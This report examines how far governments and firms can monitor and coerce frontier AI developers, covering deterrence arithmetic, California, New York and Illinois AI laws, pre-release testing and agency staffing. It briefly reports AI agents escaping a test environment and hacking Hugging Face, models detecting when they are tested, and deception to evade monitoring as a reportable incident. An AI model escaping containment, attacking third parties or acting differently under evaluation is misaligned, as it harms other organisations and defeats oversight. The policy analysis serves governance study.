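# Can governments and firms monitor and coerce frontier AI developers?

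## What does it take to monitor and coerce an AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few exist, and most are private companies. Governments, competitors and researchers disagree about how much outsiders can learn about what these developers do, and how far outsiders can make them stop if necessary. Monitoring means getting reliable information about what a developer trains, tests, uses internally and releases. Coercion means making a developer act against its preference, by threatening or imposing a penalty or by removing something it needs. Some actors can do one but not the other. A government testing institute may know a good deal about a model but have no power to stop its release. A trade ministry may be able to cut off a company's chips without knowing what the company trains on them.

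### The developers, their suppliers and the states above them

The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can download such a model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then run or alter the model.

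All of these developers need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are part of companies that own enormous numbers of chips. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at that date, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A rule that bound only those five developers would therefore probably have left most of the world's AI compute uncovered.

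There are even fewer firms further up the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

No single state has authority over every AI developer and supplier. The United States can legislate for American developers, cloud companies and chip designers, and China for Chinese developers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are home to most of the critical manufacturers, and the European Union controls entry to a large market. A home government can search premises, question staff and prosecute executives, whereas a foreign one mostly has to rely on withholding things such as chips or access to customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,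 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes withholding chips at home too, by reserving the newest ones for developers that accept oversight.

### How a frontier model is made, and where an outsider could step in

A developer first trains a neural network by running huge amounts of text and other data through it, on many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and adjusting its parameters until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A large training run needs a large building with heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for measuring computing capacity. Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, though. To interrupt training, a cloud company could end the developer's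 lease, or a government could cut off its chips or power.

The research behind a training run is much harder to detect than the run itself. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less compute than eight H100s provide. Scher considers that amount effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a developer trying to advance the frontier must still run larger, more visible tests.

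Next the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for failures of its safeguards. A government body or outside evaluator can take part, which is called pre-release testing, but only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. A licensing rule could delay the model's release at this point.

Developers then use many models internally before releasing them. This use of unreleased models is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the system is already doing useful work. The internal version may be "helpful-only", meaning it complies with any request, and it may be able to read private code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicted that developers would deploy the most advanced systems internally first.

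Outsiders have little information about internal models, because the customers, independent researchers and journalists who generate information about products on sale don't see them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on such models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing. Interrupting internal use is also difficult, because there is no sale or shipment for an authority to block.

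Release is the most visible stage, and the control that remains afterward depends on how the model is released. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can change or withdraw it, and a government can order the developer to do so. Once an open-weight model is published, other people have copies that the developer can't recall even if ordered to, so the last useful time to intervene is before publication.

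### The enforcement chain

Suppose a rule bars developers from using a new model for their own research until an outside evaluator has tested it. A company breaks the rule because the model would speed up its next training run. Five things have to happen for enforcement to work.

1. Someone outside sees the conduct. Nothing about it is public, so the first sign would probably come from an employee or from records that the law obliges the company to hand over.
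2. Someone verifies it, which means checking the facts without relying on the company's word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* names four means: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, features in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.
3. An authority decides that the conduct breaks the rule. Loose wording can defeat it here. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both address internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that they leave trigger terms such as "extensively" undefined.
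4. The authority has legal or physical reach: a court order that binds the company, say, or control over its chips.
5. It imposes a cost that the developer believed, at the time of the decision, would come.

If any one of these is absent, the process stops, and the others cannot make up for it. A regulator with proof and a clear rule, but no reach, can do little beyond publishing what it knows. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven US security regimes in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identifies four elements: institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. Where even one was underdeveloped, compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more frequent. This evidence concerns elements that were weak rather than missing altogether.

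AI policies often lack enforcement powers or a way to detect breaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which, including the UK AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in its sample, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Research also has a gap after detection. Koopmanschap and Barten map the policies in eight proposals for international agreements, but they leave open what response would follow a detected breach and what it would take for that response to deter.

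The links also depend on each other. An authority often needs legal reach to get any information, but it needs some information to know where to use that reach. Kwon and Casper find this problem in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Act would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but they would have no reason to ask for them when a system is used only internally.

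Which step fails first depends on the developer. Scher distinguishes established companies, covert state projects, and independent academics or small groups. OpenAI and DeepSeek are publicly known, so the first difficulty is monitoring what happens inside them. A government or firm would first have to discover that a covert state project exists.

### When a threat deters

Most enforcement is supposed to work without punishing anybody, because the threat is enough. The standard account of when it is enough comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. For a developer this gives a simple condition. A rule deters when

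p × c × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, c the chance that the sanction is then imposed, F the cost of the sanction to the developer, and G its gain from breaking the rule. Seeing and verifying determine p. The decision and the authority's reach largely determine c. Because the three terms multiply, a zero in any of them brings the whole threat to zero.

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion would gain $500 million by breaking a rule. The penalty is either a fine of 3% of turnover, the maximum the EU AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models, or exclusion from a market worth $8 billion to the company.

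| Sanction | F | p | c | Expected cost | Deters a gain of $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 0.2 | 1 | $240 million | No |
| Loss of a market | $8 billion | 0.2 | 1 | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Loss of a market, doubtful follow-through | $8 billion | 0.2 | 0.25 | $400 million | No |

The fine does not deter the developer, even though it is more than twice the gain and certain to follow detection. It would deter only if the chance of detection exceeded 42% or the fine rose above 6.25% of turnover. Losing the market is a far heavier sanction, but it also fails to deter if the developer thinks that a court, a minister or an ally will probably block it. At these odds of detection, it deters only if c, the chance that the sanction follows detection, is above 0.31.

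The turnover in the example is realistic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion in October. The gain is, if anything, low, because it equals less than five days of the invented company's turnover, and a breach that brought a leading model to market a month early could well be worth more. Developers also have large bills. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

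In ordinary regulation the condition is often much easier to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data-protection law in which compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum penalty is 2.5 billion and reputational damage adds another billion. A 3% joint probability of breach and detection is enough to make compliance the better choice, so the fine is large enough and the constraint is the regulator's ability to detect breaches. The penalty there is 25 times what the company saves by disobeying, whereas the fine in the AI example is 2.4 times the gain, so even a better-staffed regulator might not detect violations often enough to meet the condition.

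Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of its odds of being punished. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the field, adds that when a regulator spends more on detection, it may take some time for anyone to notice and behave differently. Settlements weaken the threat, since a company settles only if that lowers its expected penalty. Wrongful sanctions also weaken it, because a company that may be punished even if it complies gains less by complying. Suppose that investigators are as likely to look into a compliant developer as a guilty one, and that a compliant developer under investigation has a one-in-ten chance of losing the $8 billion market. The deterrent in the table's second row then drops from $1.6 billion to $1.44 billion.

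A government could avoid some of these detection problems by punishing harm only after it occurs. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and the harm might exceed that. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis favours penalising the dangerous act itself in such cases, because smaller sanctions then suffice. However, the regulator must then detect conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, with no victim to report it.

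### What the model leaves out

Reputation is the easiest omission to fix. A developer can lose customers over an accusation even if the sanction never takes effect. According to the prospectus that Nolan describes, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. If detection causes a loss L whether or not the sanction takes effect, the expected cost becomes p × (c × F + L). In the table's last row, an L of more than $500 million would restore deterrence.

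The model also treats a developer as a single actor that seeks only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and employees will receive shares that carry votes on certain limited matters. Directors of such a company might refuse a profitable breach, or accept a heavy fine for doing something they thought right. Employees also have influence beyond their votes, because those who object can resign or inform the authorities, and informing the authorities raises p.

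Personal liability makes the executive or engineer who would have to carry out a breach weigh the risk of prison, whereas a fine falls on the company. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research worldwide would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

The most serious omission is the case of a developer that believes it must win a race. Kwon and Casper observe that companies have strong incentives to use their best systems internally where a lead in capability could be decisive. If the invented developer values that lead at $50 billion, then with p at 0.2 and c at 1 the sanction would have to cost it more than $250 billion, over six times its turnover. A threatened fine will hardly ever be that large. The other kind of coercion is to remove something the developer needs, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation.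 It works differently from deterrence because a company without chips cannot train a large model, whatever it believed about the odds of being caught. The authority still has to know whom to cut off and have the power to do it.

### Ability, willingness and desirability

Arguments about controlling AI developers often conflate whether it can be done, whether anyone would try, and whether it would be desirable. The first two questions need separate answers because the same value of c can have different causes. A developer may estimate c at 0.25 because the regulator has weak legal powers, or because the regulator has strong powers but the government prefers not to use them against a national champion. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but more lawyers and inspectors would help in the first and do little in the second.

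Governments also weigh their own gains and losses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, which gives them reason both to watch developers closely and to avoid slowing them down. The cases and proposals of 2026 concern whether governments and firms are able and willing to coerce developers. Whether they should depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and how far one trusts those doing the coercing, so a person can think worldwide control is feasible and still oppose it.

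## What can outsiders see inside a frontier developer?

Most information about frontier developers comes from the developers themselves. They publish safety documents, report certain accidents and let government testers examine some of their models. Employees, auditors and journalists add information that a company might have withheld. Three US states have passed laws that require some of the developers' disclosures: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

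All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm DLA Piper's comparison, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have until 2028 to meet the Illinois law's heaviest duties.

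| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Confidential, normally every three months | Confidential, normally every three months | Confidential, normally every three months |
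| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026, and no penalty under it is known as of early December. In January the state's attorney general sent the frontier developer xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexually explicit images that its chatbot Grok had generated without the consent of the people shown, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). SB 53 doesn't cover such images because it deals with catastrophes.

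### Frameworks and system cards

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

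In the framework, a large developer has to explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document on a model's tests and behaviour that developers commonly publish at launch, can serve as this report.

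These documents show what the developer looked for and what it chose to say about the results. They are hard to compare because SB 53 sets no standard for the tests. Developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), from the last days before the bill passed. They may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives nobody a right to read it on request.

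A large developer is liable to a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a changed version with its reasons, so the public version can be up to a month out of date. The penalty is also small relative to a large developer's revenue. The hypothetical developer in the deterrence example, with a turnover of $40 billion, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A hundred violations in California would cost it less than one day's revenue, so any real deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of being caught.

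### Incident reports

How much a state learns from incident reports depends more on the definition of an incident than on the deadline. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
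4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can occur before somebody is hurt or a great deal of property is lost. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and used them quietly, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to California. An earlier draft covered more incidents. According to the committee's analysis, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, among other changes, to meet opponents' concerns.

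In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois define incidents in almost the same words as California, so under California's interpretation neither state would have received a report of this hack. Their shorter deadlines mean they will receive reports sooner, but only about the same few events.

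The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, whereas the 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which leaves it less room to put off reaching a conclusion. None of the three deadlines helps if the developer never notices the incident. Members of the public can also submit reports, but few would know of an incident inside a company.

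The public learns very little from this system. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and California's annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will be anonymised. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Government testing before release

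Testing lets a government learn about a model without relying on the developer's description of it. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that became CAISSI in autumn 2026. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

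Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version would refuse to help with a cyberattack, for example, so testers could not use it to measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the safeguards. They still need the ordinary version to test how hard the safeguards are to get around. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret information about weapons or computer networks, and staff from other agencies can take part.

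NIST's announcement does not promise testers model weights, training data, source code, a minimum testing period or the power to delay a release. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model, as a thief might, and examine its internal activity. A tester who can only send the model questions through the developer's servers depends on the developer for everything else. The agreements are voluntary, so the developer also decides which models to offer and when. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in an evaluation weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

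On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second channel, under the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

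The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would seem to comply with the framework. The benchmarks concern cyber abilities and would reveal little about other abilities, such as whether a model could help with biological weapons. Because the benchmarks are classified, the public and most state officials cannot learn what level of ability brings a model under the framework. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria.

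The order also rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, in a clause that Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless argues that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could become practices that companies feel obliged to follow. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If enough of them do, the government will regularly see new models early, though any one company could still refuse.

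### Auditors, employees and the press

From 2028 Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The version of the bill that the state Senate passed entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

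The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An audit could therefore find that a developer has faithfully followed a weak plan. The developer redacts the report before the state receives it, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. California's SB 53 also once had an audit requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators removed it. The outside auditors that developers promised under a White House accord in September 2026 are a separate, voluntary arrangement.

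Employees can reveal things that official documents would not show, such as a skipped test or a manager's decision to override a warning. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

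SB 53's whistleblower protections, however, cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who works on training speed and comes across alarming results isn't covered. An older California statute, which SB 53 leaves intact, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities, so the engineer is most exposed when the danger breaks no law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

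Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois bill extends its new protection to people who talk to journalists. Leaks can still expose a company that has misled everyone else, but they depend on someone taking the risk, and reporters can't compel the release of documents that would settle a dispute. Initial reporting overstated OpenAI's revenue by $20 billion, even though revenue is much easier to establish than what a company's unreleased models can do.

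### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires public disclosures about an individual model only when its developer deploys it, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party, so a developer's own use doesn't count. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January, starts using it for its own research that day and releases it on 1 July. SB 53 requires no public document about the model until July, and by then the company may have used it to help build its successor. If the company never releases the model, it never has to publish a transparency report about it.

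The state gets slightly more, because a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. On the standard schedule, the first summary covering the hypothetical model would arrive around the end of March, after three months of use. In California a developer can set another "reasonable" schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it. Developers only have to summarise assessments they have made, so a company whose framework calls for few of them will have little to submit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public.

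The Office of Emergency Services can also do little to check what it receives. SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying tests or examine the model. The law also doesn't require a summary to state how capable the model is, how many copies are running or what they have access to. There is no standard procedure for reporting such facts, and no legal definition of the extensive internal use that frameworks must address.

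The federal government can test models in this area only when developers allow it. CAISI has tested unreleased models, which shows that access before release is practical. Under the June order, a developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but the period of up to 30 days is counted back from a release to trusted partners, so it is undefined for a model with no planned release. States can learn even less about work done for the federal government, because SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

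The Illinois audits could change this more than any other measure in the three laws. The auditor checks the rules on internal use, among others, so from 2028 an outsider will have a legal right to see the records behind a developer's claims about that use. But the audits are annual, so a company could train a model, use it for months and replace it between two audits.

### How governments have learned of incidents

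SB 53 follows an approach that Ziosi's report calls "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. Defenders argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that governments first need better evidence. But transparency is enough by itself only if disclosure reveals the events that matter early enough to act on them.

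The two California incidents of 2026 give that idea little support. xAI's Grok was a public product, so people outside the company could see what it produced. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test broke into another company's systems, so there was a victim who could notice. SB 53 did not require a report in either case. If the agents had escaped the test but stayed on OpenAI's own servers, there might have been no outside witness, and SB 53 would still not have required a report unless the event met its definition of an incident. Two cases are a small sample, and a biased one because nobody can count the incidents that stayed secret.

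Governments discover things for themselves mainly through testing. It is hard to judge how much they discover, because NIST says how many evaluations CAISI has done but not how many problems it found, or how many of those the developer had already reported. There is still no public case of a US agency using a frontier AI law to uncover something a developer had hidden.

Published commitments can still make the other sources of information more useful. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, an employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of law, so the older whistleblower statute protects them even if the new one doesn't apply. Auditors also need a written commitment to compare with the company's conduct. Both uses depend on how specific the framework is. An employee can see when a company breaks a promise to test every model for a named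 ability before internal use, but a promise to take appropriate precautions is almost impossible to break.

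## Do the oversight agencies have enough staff, money and independence?

Someone in government has to run the tests, read what developers submit and follow up when something looks wrong. Compliance capacity means the staff, money, skills and legal access needed to follow a rule, or to check and enforce it. Four bodies in the United States and Europe matter most for this work. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls, which require a government licence to transfer certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons.

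| Body | Size | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff in 2026 | No |
| EU AI Office | 71 people in its two main AI enforcement units, summer 2026 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| BIS | $235 million in fiscal 2026; 585 positions in 2024 | Only through export controls |

### CAISI and UK AISI

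For 2026, CAISI has a $10 million appropriation and $5 million from a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the appropriation and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

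Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, about 5,400 times CAISI's annual budget. Its multi-year purchase commitments and leases are about 60,000 times that budget. These ratios exaggerate the problem, because examining a model costs far less than building one, but they show how easily a developer could outbid either institute for a researcher.

UK AISI has more public results than CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published document on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's work is classified, so it may have found others that were not published. CAISI doesn't seem to lack talent. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, heads its safety work, and many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington.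 But no federal agency or developer is legally required to act on its findings. Besides testing American models, CAISI's $15 million must cover evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the legal powers that the two testing institutes lack, but few people to use them. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and another examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The two units together employed 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission was advertising contract posts for both and expected about 40 more positions to open during 2027. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports both units.

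*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills every new post, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Some of them will work on other parts of the AI Act, so that figure overstates the staff available to supervise general-purpose models. The office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

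Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had years of experience from competition cases. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

### BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is much bigger than the other three, though AI is only part of its work. It licenses exports ranging from firearms to supercomputers, investigates imports for possible tariffs and polices foreign technology in cars. Its enforcement agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, but a bill summarised by the Senate Appropriations Committee provided $235 million.

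For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $450 million for BIS. The head of BIS told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. These officials check whether foreign buyers use American technology as they said they would.

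BIS's FY 2027 funding request covers 1,077 positions in total, though Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* describes them as an addition to the workforce. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade-law firm, lists 465 new posts: 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers, 40 officers abroad and 40 people for tariff work. That leaves 612 existing positions, slightly more than the 585 in 2024.

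Congress has not yet enacted the increase. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. The House committee's bill would also cut NIST, CAISI's parent institute, by 29.6%, though that cut need not fall on CAISI. Both chambers have passed a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December, broadly at 2026 levels (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

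New positions don't help much if experienced people leave. By spring 2026 the bureau had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its headcount, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Turnover among the staff who write rules and review licences was nearly 20%, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. An office for coordinating export controls with allies was empty. The bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, still recommended long-term workforce planning, and the Commerce Department agreed.

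Licences have also taken longer. The average across all licences was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count, which covers older chips as well as advanced ones.

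More licensing officers might not clear the backlog. Several people told the reporters that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although the bureau handles more than a hundred a day and earlier heads rarely intervened. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer political control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. The same person called many of the departing staff disgruntled. The White House says earlier administrations approved sensitive exports without proper scrutiny.

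Kessler's testimony also offers evidence of tougher enforcement, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few cases can produce a total that large. Three recent settlements that Kessler names, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, add up to $383 million. These settlements show that BIS can punish large companies when it has a case, but they don't show what share of violations it detects.

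Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible on the 2025 figures, since the new agents and their support staff would cost nearly $152 million. However, if enforcement works and companies obey because they expect to be caught, there will be fewer fines to collect.

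Some inaction has little to do with staffing. Warren's letter of July 2026 states that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist of foreign companies, since October 2025. It added 465 entries in 2023. The letter cites a Reuters report that the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had deemed security risks. If that report is right, the bureau had already assessed these firms and the administration chose not to list them.

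### Political control of CAISI

An agency can also lose capacity when politicians control who runs it and what it may publish. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking in August about the missing reports.

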